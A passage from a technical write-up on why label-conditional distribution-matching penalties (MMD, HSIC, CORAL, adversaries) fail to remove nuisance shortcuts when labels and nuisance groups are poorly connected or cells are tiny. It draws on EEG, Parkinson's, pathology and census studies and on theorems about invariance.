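With more than two labels, overlap can hold even when the graph is disconnected. Suppose hospital A treats only pneumonia and heart failure, and hospital B treats only asthma and bronchitis. Each hospital has two labels, but its style still narrows the four possible labels to two, and the penalty for using that style is zero. The published proof has a gap here. It extends the argument beyond two labels by replacing the flipped label with "any label y′ with worse risk", but a predictor that only narrows the choice to A's two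 conditions does better than a constant guess on both. Checking overlap without also checking the graph is therefore not enough when there are more than two labels.

### Marginal matching erases the label

Marginal matching fails in the opposite way. If Y = g(Z) and φ(X) ⟂ Z, then φ(X) is also independent of g(Z), which is the label:

φ(X) ⟂ Z implies φ(X) ⟂ Y

When each group contains only one label, matching feature distributions across whole groups removes the shortcut along with all information about the label. A classifier that uses these features can then do no better than always guessing the most common label. With two hospitals of equal size, one with only positive cases and the other with only negative ones, the error is at least 50%. A weak penalty does less damage, but as it removes information about the hospital, it also removes information about the label.

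Lin, Wu and Jung (2026), in *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models*, ran into this problem with electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They took features from three pretrained networks and used a method called LEACE to remove the directions from which a linear classifier could identify the person. In their main tests on data where each person had recordings with both labels, this raised label accuracy by 6 to 12 percentage points. They didn't report a change in accuracy for data where each person had only one label, such as a comparison of Alzheimer's patients with healthy people. There, the difference between the average patient and the average healthy person is also a difference between people, so removing identity removes it "by construction".

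### People who each have one diagnosis

Medical data often have this structure because a diagnosis belongs to a person, while a dataset may contain hundreds of recordings of each person. If Z is the person's identity, every group has one label. *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods meant to work on new people, lists 26 public EEG datasets. Twenty have several labels per person, such as different emotions or imagined movements. Four have one label per person, all for detecting Alzheimer's disease, and the survey leaves the other two unclassified. All seven adversarial methods in the survey appear only with datasets that have several labels per person, so their results are little evidence of how well these methods would work for diagnosis.

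Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Performance Degradation in Cross-Subject EEG Classification?*, tested both kinds of label on the same recordings of 50 people. One task was to predict whether a person had Parkinson's disease, and the other was which of two types of stimulus the person had just received. They also shuffled the labels. For Parkinson's disease, they reassigned diagnoses between people, so all of a person's recordings still shared one label, which could be wrong. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the rates of missed cases and false alarms. Random guessing would score about 50.

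| Task | People seen in training | New people | Seen people, shuffled labels | New people, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus (both labels per person) | 65.25 | 64.35 | 49.77 | 48.92 |
| Parkinson's (one label per person) | 98.35 | 67.69 | 98.15 | 49.60 |

With shuffled diagnoses, the network had nothing medical to learn, but it scored almost as well on people it had seen as it did with real diagnoses. It had learned g(Z), a lookup table from person to label. A network trained to identify the 50 people scored 98.59, so the recordings contain more than enough information to learn this table. The network trained on real diagnoses scored 67.69 on new people, which suggests that it also learned something about the disease, although that score varied a lot between runs.

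These experiments didn't include a matching penalty, but the lookup table would satisfy one. A label-conditional penalty can even favour the lookup table over features that reflect the disease. Suppose two patients with the disease have tremor scores of 2 and 4, and two healthy people have scores of 1 and 3. With a linear kernel, using the tremor score as the feature gives a penalty of (2 − 4)² + (1 − 3)² = 8, because people with the same diagnosis differ in how much they shake, while the lookup table gives a penalty of zero. Increasing λ therefore pushes the network away from using tremor and towards memorising who is ill.

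More recordings of the same people don't solve the problem. In *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019) used at least 100 smartphone voice recordings from each of 22 people, half of whom had Parkinson's disease. When they shuffled the diagnoses between people, the classifier's AUC on held-out recordings of the same people was still about 0.95. The AUC with the real diagnoses fell in the middle of the shuffled results, so the classifier had probably learned little or nothing about the disease.

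The AUC for shuffled labels was lower with 42 and then 240 people. Adding people makes the lookup table longer and harder to learn, although it doesn't connect the graph. The larger samples also had fewer recordings per person (a minimum of 50 with 42 people and 10 with 240), so this comparison can't separate the effect of more people from the effect of fewer recordings per person.

A few people with both labels may not be enough either. Lin and colleagues studied a dataset on chronic stress with 70 recordings of 17 people, 14 of whom had the same label every time. The other three had both labels, so they connect the graph. An earlier evaluation with the same people in the training and test data had reported a balanced accuracy of 0.90. That was the best result from four ways to split the data, and the worst was 0.67. When Lin and colleagues tested three pretrained networks on new people,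 they got between 0.43 and 0.50. In the 14 people with one label, further training on the stress labels raised the share of feature variance that came from differences between people by 32 to 63 percentage points, but hardly changed the share associated with the label.

### Labels that occur in only one place

The reverse problem arises when a label occurs with only one nuisance value. Suppose hospital A supplies all the tumour images, while A and three other hospitals supply images of normal tissue. The graph is connected, so no rule based on the hospital alone can pass. But a feature that is 1 when an image contains a tumour in the colours of A's tissue stain, and 0 otherwise, passes exactly, because it is 1 for every tumour image in training and 0 for every normal image. At a new hospital with a different stain, it is 0 for every tumour. The penalty can't detect this because all the training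 tumours come from one hospital. The graph therefore needs to be connected, and each label also needs to occur with at least two nuisance values.

Kaai, Hossain and Rambhatla (2023), in *Bringing Equity to Classification*, call these "domain-linked" classes and tested this case on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from five hospitals. They trained on four hospitals, only one of which had tumour images, and tested on the fifth:

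| Training data and method | Tumour accuracy, training hospitals | Tumour accuracy, new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Tumours from all four hospitals, no penalty | 96.8% | 80.6% |
| Tumours from one hospital, no penalty | 96.2% | 49.6% |
| Tumours from one hospital, CORAL | 96.5% | 54.9% |

Accuracy on normal tissue at the new hospital was above 99% in all three cases, so the classifier was misclassifying many tumours as normal. A shortage of tumour images is unlikely to explain the drop, because accuracy at the training hospitals hardly changed. The usual form of CORAL, which ignores the label, recovered only about a sixth of the loss. The best of the other existing methods reached 58.7%, and a new method by Kaai and colleagues reached 67.0%. They didn't test a label-conditional penalty, but it couldn't have compared tumours between hospitals, because the training data had tumours from only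 one.

Kaai and colleagues found a more extreme case in PACS, a dataset of seven kinds of object in four artistic styles. When two of the seven kinds occurred in only one training style, ordinary training correctly classified 14.7% of the images of those two kinds in a new style, about the same as guessing among seven. CORAL classified 13.7% correctly. They also point out that an adversary can use the features of a domain-linked class to infer the domain. An adversary that doesn't receive the label therefore pushes the network to discard the features that identify the class.

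Data from camera traps, which photograph wildlife when something moves, can have both problems. The iWildCam 2020 dataset has 203,029 images from 323 cameras and 182 species labels, according to *DataS^3* (2025). *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark collection that includes these data, attributes each camera's unique mix of labels to "repeated backgrounds and habitual animals". If all of a camera's images show the same species, they form a single-label group.

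Empty photos may connect the graph. *The iWildCam 2021 Competition Dataset* (2021) reports that something other than an animal, such as wind in the trees, may trigger up to 70% of the photos at a location. If "empty" is one of the labels and nearly every camera has some empty photos, this label joins almost all the cameras into one component, and the network can no longer use the background alone as a shortcut. But a species that only one camera has photographed still has no second background, so the network incurs no penalty if it learns to recognise that species only in front of the one background.

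## Cells that contain one or a few examples

Dividing the batch size by the number of cells shows, before training, whether a label-conditional penalty will have enough examples to compare. If a batch of 256 notes with two labels is spread evenly over the cells, notes from two hospitals fall into four cells of about 64 notes each. With 3,500 caregivers instead of two hospitals, there are 7,000 cells and an average of about 0.04 notes per cell.

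It also helps to count pairs of notes from the same cell, because the penalty has to find out whether such notes resemble each other more than they resemble other notes with the same label. In a random batch of B notes, the expected number of same-cell pairs is

B(B − 1)/2 × Σ p(c)²

where p(c) is the share of all notes that belong to cell c. For B = 256 this gives:

| Nuisance variable | Cells | Notes per cell | Same-cell pairs |
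|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hospitals | 4 | 64 | 8,160 |
| 10 yes/no attributes | 2,048 | 0.125 | 16 |
| 3,500 caregivers | 7,000 | 0.04 | 4.7 |

If some caregivers write far more than others, there are more pairs, but the extra ones come from the busiest caregivers.

The middle row describes a user who records ten attributes of each note, such as whether the author dictated it or worked a night shift. Ten attributes have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so two labels give 2,048 cells. Ten separate penalties, one per attribute, would need only four cells each, but they would miss some features that depend on a combination of attributes. Suppose dictation and night work each apply to half of the notes and are unrelated. A feature that is 1 when exactly one of them applies is independent of each attribute, but not of the two together.

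A cell that is empty in a batch may still have many examples in the dataset. MIMIC-III, for example, has hundreds of notes per author on average. Feder and colleagues found that an MMD penalty on those data improved predictions at other hospitals, though less than their generated notes did. Better sampling can fill the cells in a batch when the dataset has enough examples, but it can't produce a second note by a caregiver who wrote only one.

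### Penalties that vanish

The unbiased estimate of squared MMD divides by n(n − 1), which is zero when a cell contains one example. *Two Sample Testing in High Dimension via Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2021) builds this kind of estimate from blocks of four examples, two from each sample. Code that uses the estimate therefore has to skip any cell with fewer than two notes. In a random batch from 3,500 caregivers, that leaves about five of the 12 million possible comparisons between caregivers.

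HSIC has an unbiased version too, derived in *Supervised Feature Selection via Dependence Estimation* (2007). For n notes with the same label, it is

HSIC(y) = 1/(n(n − 3)) × [ Σᵢⱼ kᵢⱼ lᵢⱼ + (Σᵢⱼ kᵢⱼ)(Σᵢⱼ lᵢⱼ)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2/(n − 2) × Σᵢ (Σⱼ kᵢⱼ)(Σⱼ lᵢⱼ) ]

where the similarity of each note to itself, kᵢᵢ or lᵢᵢ, counts as zero. *HIDE and Seek* (2025), which uses HSIC to detect false statements by language models, prefers this version for small samples and notes that it needs at least four examples. But suppose lᵢⱼ is 1 for two notes by the same caregiver and 0 otherwise, and every note has a different caregiver. Then every lᵢⱼ is zero, and because each of the three terms contains l, the estimate is exactly zero whatever the features are.

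A single matching pair has little effect on the estimate. If two of 128 notes share a caregiver, the estimate is about 1/8,000 of their similarity, corrected for how similar each is to the other notes. A user could raise λ to compensate, but then that one pair would determine the penalty's whole gradient.

Penalties on the spread within a cell also vanish when the cell contains one example. That example equals the cell's mean, so its residual is zero and the cell's covariance matrix (computed by dividing by n) contains only zeros. The covariance term in CORAL is therefore zero when it compares two such cells.

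When the whole penalty is always zero, the total loss equals the prediction loss for every λ, so Z has no effect on training. The logged penalty is zero from the first step, which is easy to mistake for successful matching.

### Penalties that oppose all variation

Biased estimates have the opposite problem. Suppose four notes with the same label come from four caregivers and have the features 1, 2, 3 and 4. With a linear kernel, the biased squared MMD between two singletons is the squared difference between their features. The sum over all six pairs of caregivers is 1 + 4 + 9 + 1 + 4 + 1 = 20. For n singletons, this sum is n² times the variance of the features, here 16 × 1.25.

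The biased HSIC for the same notes is the variance divided by n, or 1.25/4 ≈ 0.31. With a Gaussian kernel, it is (1 − the average similarity over all pairs, including self-pairs) divided by n. All these penalties are zero only when notes with the same label have identical features.

None of these formulas depends on which caregiver wrote which note, so the penalty can't distinguish a difference in style from a difference in clinical content. A feature that reflects severity of illness varies among patients with the condition, and the penalty applies to that variation too. If severity has a variance of 4 and a style feature has a variance of 1, severity contributes four times as much to the penalty.

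Such a penalty can even favour the shortcut. In the two-hospital table, suppose every note has a different author and Z records the author. The rule based on hospital A's style gives 1 for 90% of notes with the condition and 10% of the others, so its variance within each label is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. For the content rule, which is right 85% of the time for either label, the variance is 0.85 × 0.15 ≈ 0.13. The style rule therefore has both the lower prediction error in training and the lower penalty, and raising λ only increases its advantage. (Penalising variance makes more sense among notes about the same patient, which a later section covers.)

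In a face-recognition experiment by Lopez and colleagues, the training set had 190 photographs of 38 people, one per person in each of five lighting groups. If the person is the label and the lighting group is the nuisance variable, each of the 190 cells contains a single example. Lopez and colleagues used a marginal HSIC penalty on the direction of the light, which avoids these cells. The penalty doesn't conflict with the label here because each person appears equally often in each lighting group. It raised a random forest's error in predicting the lighting group from 25% to 52%, while accuracy in identifying people stayed at 75%.

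### How the number of features affects the estimate

When cells contain only a few notes, the measured differences between them are partly real and partly due to chance, and chance matters more as the number of features grows. Suppose the kernel is linear, the network computes d independent features, each with variance 1 in every cell, and two cells contain n notes each. Let δ² be the squared distance between the two cells' true means.

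The biased estimate is the squared distance between the two sample means. For each feature, each sample mean has a variance of 1/n, so the difference between the two has a variance of 2/n. Adding this up over d features gives

expected biased estimate = δ² + 2d/n

With 512 features and four notes per cell, the excess is 2 × 512/4 = 256. If δ² = 1, for example when one feature differs by one standard deviation, chance accounts for 256 of the expected 257. Reducing the spread of features within each cell would therefore remove most of the penalty.

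The unbiased estimate has the correct average, δ², but varies a lot from batch to batch. To find its variance when there is no true difference, set both means to zero. The dot product of two different notes then has mean 0 and variance d, because each feature contributes a product with variance 1. The products for different pairs of notes are uncorrelated, so their variances can be added:

- The average within each cell covers n(n − 1)/2 different pairs, so its variance is 2d/(n(n − 1)). There are two such averages.
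- The average between the cells covers n² pairs, and the formula multiplies it by 2, so it adds 4d/n².

The total is

variance of the unbiased estimate = 4d/(n(n − 1)) + 4d/n²

With d = 512 and n = 4, the variance is 170.7 + 128 = 298.7, so the standard deviation is 17.3. A true squared shift of 1 hardly changes the standard deviation and is almost impossible to detect against noise this large.

| Notes per cell | Excess of the biased estimate | Standard deviation of the unbiased estimate |
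|---|---|---|
| 2 | 512 | 39 |
| 4 | 256 | 17 |
| 16 | 64 | 4.1 |
| 64 | 16 | 1.0 |
| 256 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 0.06 |

The biased estimate's excess equals the true shift when n = 2d/δ², which is 1,024 notes per cell in this example. The unbiased estimate's standard deviation is about √(8d)/n in larger cells, so it equals the true shift when n is about √(8d)/δ², or 64 notes per cell. The required cell size therefore grows in proportion to the number of features for the biased estimate, but only with the square root of that number for the unbiased one.

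With two hospitals, a batch of 256 has about 64 notes per cell, so even this favourable case is borderline for a single batch. A shift of one standard deviation isn't trivial, because with normally distributed features, someone who knew which feature differed could guess the hospital correctly 69% of the time.

*A two-sample test for high-dimensional data with applications to gene-set testing* (Chen and Qin, 2010) derives the variance for correlated features. Its statistic, developed to compare the activity of many genes in a few patients, is the same as the unbiased squared MMD with a linear kernel. In the variance formula, the sum of the squared entries of the covariance matrix replaces d, so correlation adds noise. If every pair of the 512 features has a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation for four notes per cell rises from 17 to 43.

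Noise in the unbiased estimate matters less if it averages out over many batches. Averaging over about 300 batches of new notes would reduce the standard deviation from 17 to 1, provided the features change little in the meantime. But if a cell has only four notes in the whole dataset, the same four appear in every epoch, so their chance differences never average out.

Training can also lower the loss by spreading apart the features of a caregiver's notes in these small cells, because the unbiased estimate with a linear kernel subtracts each cell's variance divided by its size. If two caregivers each have two notes, with features −10 and 10, their means are equal and the estimate is 0 − 200/2 − 200/2 = −200. Standardising the features limits how far the loss can fall this way, but spreading the notes apart still lowers it.

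### A test with 180 cells

Penalising the prediction instead of φ(X) can reduce the noise. With one unit-variance output in place of 512 features, the excess of the biased estimate at four notes per cell falls from 256 to 0.5. The features may still depend on Z, but the hospital uses only the prediction.

*Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (Xu, 2026) tests a penalty of this kind with 180 cells. The task is to predict which of 20 occupations a person has from census data, and the nuisance variable Z is race, with nine groups. The penalty estimates the conditional mutual information between the prediction and Z given Y by averaging the predicted probabilities in each cell and measuring how far this average is from the average for the whole label.

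Batches of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 gave similar trade-offs between accuracy and dependence, even though a batch of 512 averages fewer than three people per cell. This is encouraging, but the main dataset had only 2,576 people, and five-fold cross-validation leaves about 2,060 for training. If Xu used that dataset here, batches of 2,048 and 4,096 would both contain practically the whole training set, so the comparison would effectively cover only three batch sizes.

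Xu also gives a formula for the upward bias when the penalty counts definite predictions instead of averaging probabilities:

bias ≈ K(Y) × (K(U) − 1) × (K(Z) − 1) / (2B)

Here K(Y), K(U) and K(Z) are the numbers of labels, possible predictions and nuisance values. For a binary prediction, two hospitals and a batch of 256, the bias is 0.004. With 3,500 caregivers instead of two hospitals, the formula gives 13.7, which is impossible because the conditional mutual information with a yes/no prediction can't exceed log 2 ≈ 0.69. The formula holds only for large samples, and it fails even for Xu's task at a batch size of 512, where it gives 3.0 but the maximum is log 9 ≈ 2.2. Training may still have worked because averaged probabilities vary less than definite predictions.

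When every note has a different caregiver, Xu's penalty becomes the average divergence between each note's prediction and the average prediction for its label. It then penalizes all variation in the predictions, just as the biased MMD penalizes all variation in the features.

Xu found that rescaling the gradients of the prediction loss and the penalty to the same size made the penalty much more effective. This could hurt when cells are nearly empty, because if only two or three pairs of notes contribute to the penalty, rescaling gives their noise as much influence as the prediction loss.

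### An adversary with one class per note

Small cells can also be a problem for a conditional adversary, even though it doesn't need pairs of notes to compute its loss. If every note has a unique identifier, the adversary has one class per note and can succeed by memorising the training set.

Even a linear adversary can do this. Suppose the network scales all feature vectors to the same length, and the adversary's weights for each class are the features of the one note in that class. Each note's dot product with itself is then larger than its dot product with any other note, so the adversary identifies every note correctly as long as no two have identical features. This works for any number of notes, even if they have no style in common.

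If the adversary has memorised the notes, the encoder can prevent accurate predictions only by giving all notes with the same label identical features, as with the biased MMD. If the adversary learns too slowly to memorise them, its predictions stay close to uniform and the encoder gets almost no useful gradient, as with the unbiased estimates. The adversary's size and learning rate determine which of these happens, and the user can't learn anything about writing style from either outcome.

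If a caregiver wrote several notes, the user can withhold one and test whether the adversary recognises its author. If the adversary can tell who wrote the training notes but not the withheld ones, it has memorised notes instead of learning styles.

An adversary that receives the label can work well when Z has few values. In Xu's occupation task, with conditional mutual information limited to 0.005 for every method, the average AUC across occupations was 0.60 with Xu's penalty, 0.59 with an adversary that received the true label and 0.53 with one that did not. The gap between the first two is within the variation across folds. The result fits the theoretical case for giving the adversary the label, but Z had only nine values (race groups), so the adversary had no unique identifiers to memorise.

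### Larger batches

The offline regression by Pogodin and colleagues makes large batches less necessary, except when Z is a unique identifier. Larger batches help penalties computed within the batch, because the number of same-cell pairs grows with the square of the batch size. A random batch of 2,560 notes from 3,500 caregivers has about 468 such pairs, 100 times as many as a batch of 256. Gradient accumulation, which adds up the gradients of several small batches before each update, doesn't have this advantage. Ten separate batches of 256 contain only about 47 same-cell pairs, because notes in different batches are never paired.

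To see how many pairs are enough, pool the comparisons over all caregivers. Take the average similarity of same-cell pairs, subtract the average similarity of pairs from different cells with the same label, and double the result. If all cells have the same size, this equals the average unbiased squared MMD over all pairs of caregivers. With many caregivers, independent unit-variance features and no true differences, its standard deviation is about

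2 × √(d/P)

where P is the number of same-cell pairs for that label. With 512 features, a standard deviation of 1 requires about 2,048 pairs per label, and random batches from 3,500 caregivers would need about 7,600 notes to supply them.

Lopez and colleagues warn that a penalty computed on each batch could do harm if the batch is too small to estimate HSIC, though they didn't see this problem in their experiments. But their penalty was marginal, so they didn't have to split each batch by label.

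### Choosing the caregivers first

Drawing a few caregivers and then several notes from each usually takes less compute than enlarging the batch. The table shows the effect for a batch of 256 notes, 128 per label. The last column is the standard deviation of the pooled estimate with 512 features.

| Caregivers in the batch | Notes per cell | Same-cell pairs per label | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
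| 2 | 64 | 4,032 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 16 | 960 | 1.6 |
| 32 | 4 | 192 | 3.3 |
| 64 | 2 | 64 | 5.7 |
| Random draw from 3,500 | 0.04 | 2.3 | about 30 |

With 32 caregivers and four notes per cell, the noise is about a ninth of that in a random batch of the same size. Using only two caregivers gives the least noise, but that batch contains no information about the other 3,498. Using a moderate number of caregivers, with new ones in every batch, is a reasonable compromise.

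This works well only if the dataset has enough notes per cell. In the running example, each caregiver has five notes, so at least three share a label and every caregiver can supply a pair. But the same few notes are reused repeatedly, and caregivers whose notes all have one label can't supply a pair for the other label.

Sampling can't fix cells that contain only one note. If the sampler draws that note twice to fill a quota, the penalty counts the two copies as separate notes. This brings back the self-pairs that the unbiased estimate is supposed to exclude, and with them the pressure against all variation. Excluding caregivers with only one note avoids this, but then the penalty affects their styles only to the extent that they resemble other caregivers' styles.

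### Memory banks

A memory bank stores features from earlier batches so that the penalty can compare new notes with old ones. With 3,500 caregivers and 7,000 cells, a bank that holds the last 100 batches of 256 notes contains 3.7 notes per cell on average. Storing one running mean per cell takes less memory, about 14 megabytes for 512 features.

The stored features come from earlier versions of the network, so they are slightly out of date. The penalty compares a new note's similarity to old notes from its own cell with its similarity to old notes from other cells. The error cancels in this comparison if training has since shifted all features by the same amount, but not if it has moved the cells differently, which is what the penalty is meant to achieve. A short bank limits this error but supplies fewer pairs.

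A bank that covers more than one epoch also contains older copies of the current notes, which the code has to exclude because they are self-pairs too. A singleton then has nothing left to be compared with, however large the bank is.

### Shrinkage

Shrinkage replaces each cell's mean with a compromise between that mean and the mean of all notes with the same label:

estimated mean = w × cell mean + (1 − w) × label mean, with w = n/(n + σ²/τ²)

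σ² is the variance of a feature within cells, and τ² is the variance of the true cell means. Small cells get a low weight w, which prevents the large differences that arise by chance in the biased estimate.

But shrinkage also removes most of the signal. In the example with 512 features and an average squared shift of 1 between cells, σ² = 1 and τ² = 1/1,024, so w = n/(n + 1,024). With four notes per cell, w is about 0.004. The expected squared distance between two cells falls from 257 to about 0.004, so the penalty almost vanishes. If no cell has two notes, we can't estimate w from the data, because we can't separate the variation within cells from the variation between them.

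Shrinkage is more useful when you can tell from the nuisance values which groups are alike. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021) apply a similar idea to reweighting in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*. They predict pneumonia from chest X-rays and use the parts of the image outside the lungs as the nuisance variable, so nuisance values hardly ever repeat. They weight each image by p(y)/p(y | z) to make the label y and the nuisance z independent.

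If every z is unique, counting gives p(y | z) = 1 for each image. If the labels are also equally common, every image gets the same weight and the correlation remains. Puli and colleagues instead train a model to predict the label from the nuisance, which gives similar weights to images that have the same label and look alike outside the lungs. The method requires every label to be possible for every nuisance value, and it works only because pixels, unlike patient numbers, can be similar.

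## High-dimensional features and models that fit the training data perfectly

The penalty is easy to estimate with thousands of notes in every cell, but it can still fail to remove the shortcut. When there are many features, some combination of style features may happen to have the same distribution within each label at every training hospital. A network that can memorise its training notes can also make the penalty small on those notes but not on new ones.

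### Style features that match by coincidence

Suppose there are two style features. Among patients with the condition, they average (1, 3) at hospital A and (3, 1) at hospital B. Among the other patients, they average (−1, −3) at A and (−3, −1) at B. Each feature differs between the hospitals, but their sum averages 4 at both hospitals for patients with the condition and −4 at both for the others. A label-conditional penalty on differences in means is therefore zero for the sum, even though the sum contains only style information. Adding a third hospital with averages of (1, 1) for patients with the condition and (−1, −1) for the others would make the penalty positive for the sum and for every other nonzero linear combination of the two features.

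With d_s style features, a combination like this usually exists for up to d_s hospitals, so a penalty that compares only means may need more hospitals than style features.

In *Iterative Feature Matching*, Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) prove that matching covariances as well can reduce this number dramatically. In their model, the label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and in environment e the features are

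content | Y ~ N(Y μ₁, Σ₁), with r dimensions

style | Y ~ N(Y μ₂ᵉ, Σ₂ᵉ), with d_s dimensions

The content distribution is the same in every environment, while the style features vary in mean and covariance, and each style covariance has a random component. The learner receives only linear mixtures of all d = r + d_s features. The style means in the test environments have the opposite sign from training, so a classifier that relies on style does badly.

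The algorithm, Iterative Feature Matching (IFM), works as follows:

1. Divide the training environments into separate subsets.
2. On the first subset, find the largest set of feature directions whose label-conditional covariances agree in all of its environments, and discard the rest. (Chen and colleagues match E[φφᵀ | Y], which also includes the means.)
3. Repeat this on the next subset with the remaining directions, until only r are left.
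4. Train a classifier on those r features, using all the environments.

Content directions always match, so choosing the largest set keeps them. Style directions can match by coincidence, but a large set of them is unlikely to. In each additional environment, only one variance has to match for a single direction, but 5,050 variances and covariances have to match for 100 directions. A few environments are therefore enough to remove at least half of the style directions. The remaining style directions matched by coincidence in the first subset, so they are no more likely than the others to match in the next one.

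With high probability, IFM finds the best content-only classifier after a number of rounds proportional to log d_s. Each round needs a constant number of environments, up to additional logarithmic factors. For example, halving a set of 512 style features nine times leaves one feature.

Ordinary training and invariant risk minimisation (IRM) can fail in this model with as many as d_s environments. IRM, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, looks for features on which the same classifier is optimal in every environment:

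minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ φ), subject to w minimising Rₑ(w′ ∘ φ) over w′ for every e

Here Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. IRM's constraint is closer to the calibration condition, Y ⟂ Z | φ(X), than to label-conditional matching. In this Gaussian model, the best weight for a single feature is its mean for Y = 1 divided by its variance. Chen and colleagues prove that with up to d_s environments and linearly independent style means, some style-only feature has a mean equal to its variance in every environment. Its best weight is then 1 everywhere, so it satisfies the constraint. For ordinary training, they show that a linear classifier can have an error of at least 50% in every test environment if its training accuracy is well above what content alone allows.

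### Tests of feature matching

Chen and colleagues also simulated data with 3 content features and 32 style features, using 1,000 examples per environment and between 3 and 15 environments. IFM was the most accurate method for a given number of environments. A label-conditional version of CORAL also needed far fewer environments than IRM or ordinary training.

For a more realistic test, they added a row of 28 noise pixels to handwritten digits. In training, the average noise depended on the digit and its covariance on the environment, while in the test data the noise was unrelated to the digit. IFM's matching step has no prediction loss and would not have found features that help to identify the digit, so they instead applied CORAL at one or more layers of a network with layers of 128, 50 and 24 units:

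| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 56.0% |
| IRM | 56.1% |
| CORAL, last layer only | 65.2% |
| CORAL, all layers, separate environments for each | 75.5% |
| CORAL, all layers, all environments for each | 77.9% |

Matching clearly helped, but each digit had plenty of images, about 450 in each of 12 environments. Chen and colleagues also chose the penalty weights by test accuracy, which favours methods with more settings to tune. Using separate environments for each layer, as the proof requires, gave slightly worse results than using all the environments for every layer. When every layer had 24 units, matching at all layers gained only about 3 points over matching at the last layer alone.

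### More environments or more notes in each

The theorem assumes unlimited examples in every environment. Chen and colleagues made this assumption to isolate the effect of the number of environments, but a hospital with a fixed dataset has fewer examples per environment as it adds environments. If 20,000 notes are split evenly between two labels, dividing them into E equal environments leaves 10,000/E notes for each label in each environment.

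Suppose there are 512 style features. Ruling out coincidental matches in the means takes 513 environments, which leaves fewer than 20 notes per cell. By the earlier calculation for the unbiased MMD, detecting a shift of one standard deviation in one of the 512 features takes about 64 notes per cell, which allows at most 156 environments. If IFM needed three environments in each of nine rounds, 27 environments would be enough, and each cell would have 370 notes.

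Even 370 notes would be too few to match covariances directly. A covariance matrix for 512 features has 131,328 distinct entries, and 370 notes can vary in at most 370 directions, so the estimated variance in a cell is zero in at least 142 directions, whatever the true variance. The user would have to reduce the number of features first.

Another algorithm in the same paper shows how much the theory depends on unlimited data. It subtracts the covariance of one environment from that of another, using only examples with Y = 1. With unlimited data, the content part cancels exactly, so the remainder identifies the style directions, and two environments are enough. With a finite sample, the cancellation is only approximate and the algorithm could discard content too; Chen and colleagues call it "extremely brittle".

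A strong penalty carries a similar risk if useful features differ by chance between small environments. *DivIL* (2025) calls the loss of useful features "over-invariance" and attributes it to a lack of diverse environments and excessive regularisation. Splitting one hospital's notes at random makes this worse because it creates smaller cells without adding variation in style.

### Perfect training accuracy can rule out invariance

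A model with enough parameters can classify every training example correctly, which is called interpolation. Interpolating models often still do well on new data from the same source. *Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) proves that they can fail badly when the source changes, whatever penalty or training method produced them.

Their model has two environments, such as hospitals A and B, with N₁ and N₂ notes. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the features are

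x | y ~ N(y μ_c + y θ μ_s, σ²I)

The vector μ_c is the content signal, and the orthogonal vector μ_s is the style signal. The number θ determines how style relates to the label, and only θ differs between the hospitals. A linear classifier w predicts the sign of ⟨w, x⟩. Its robust error is its highest error over all θ between −1 and 1. In this model, label-conditional matching requires ⟨w, μ_s⟩ = 0.

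The theorem concerns classifiers that separate the training data with some margin γ > 0, meaning that every training example satisfies

y⟨w, x⟩ / ‖w‖ > γ√(σ²d)

Let N = N₁ + N₂. Take any N₁ and N₂ above 65, any γ up to 1/(4√N) and any target error ε > 0, with θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ > −N₁γ/√(288N₂). Theorem 1 states that for some signal strengths, noise level and number of features d > N, each of the following holds with probability at least 99%:

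1. A two-stage algorithm, described below, finds a classifier with robust error below ε.
2. The average of yx over the training data separates the data with a margin above 1/(4√N).
3. If μ_c and μ_s point in random directions, every classifier that a learner obtains from the data and that has margin γ has a robust error of at least 50%.

The proof of the third statement starts from the classifier's error at a given θ:

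error = Q( (⟨w, μ_c⟩ + θ⟨w, μ_s⟩) / (σ‖w‖) )

Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. If ⟨w, μ_s⟩ ≥ ⟨w, μ_c⟩ > 0, the numerator is zero or negative at θ = −1, so the error is at least 50%. We still need to show that the margin forces w to depend this heavily on style.

Only the part of the classifier w in the span of the training data matters. The data contain almost no information about the signals' components outside that span, and in high dimensions a direction chosen without such information is nearly orthogonal to both signals. The classifier is therefore effectively a weighted sum of training examples, w = Σ βᵢyᵢxᵢ.

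The noise vectors of different examples are also nearly orthogonal, so whether w classifies an example correctly with a margin depends mostly on that example's own weight, which has to be positive. But if θ₂ = 0, only hospital A's notes contain the style signal, and removing it from w would require those notes' weights to sum to about zero.

For example, take 800 notes from A and 100 from B with equal weights, and make μ_s twice as long as μ_c. Apart from noise, w is then proportional to 900μ_c + 800μ_s. If μ_c has length 1, ⟨w, μ_c⟩ is 900 and ⟨w, μ_s⟩ is 800 × 4 = 3,200, so the classifier is wrong more often than right at θ = −1. Giving B's notes more weight would dilute the style signal, but it would also lengthen w and reduce the margin on A's notes. The proof shows that the ratio of ⟨w, μ_s⟩ to ⟨w, μ_c⟩ is at least roughly

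(‖μ_s‖² / ‖μ_c‖²) × N₁γ/√N₂

The classifier w = μ_c is invariant and separates the data, but no learner can reliably select it over the other classifiers that separate the data.

The theorem covers only linear classifiers, and it shows that bad cases exist, not that every dataset is one. The proof also assumes that d is at least proportional to N², which for 20,000 notes would mean hundreds of millions of features.

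### Why the penalty can look satisfied

In the two-hospital table, a network could predict the condition from house style and memorise the 2,000 exceptions. Its training predictions would then all be correct, so within each label they would be identical at both hospitals, and a label-conditional penalty on the predictions would be zero. Among new patients with the condition, the network could still detect every case at A but miss every case at B. A penalty on φ(X) isn't automatically zero, but a network flexible enough to memorise labels may also manage to align the features of its training notes.

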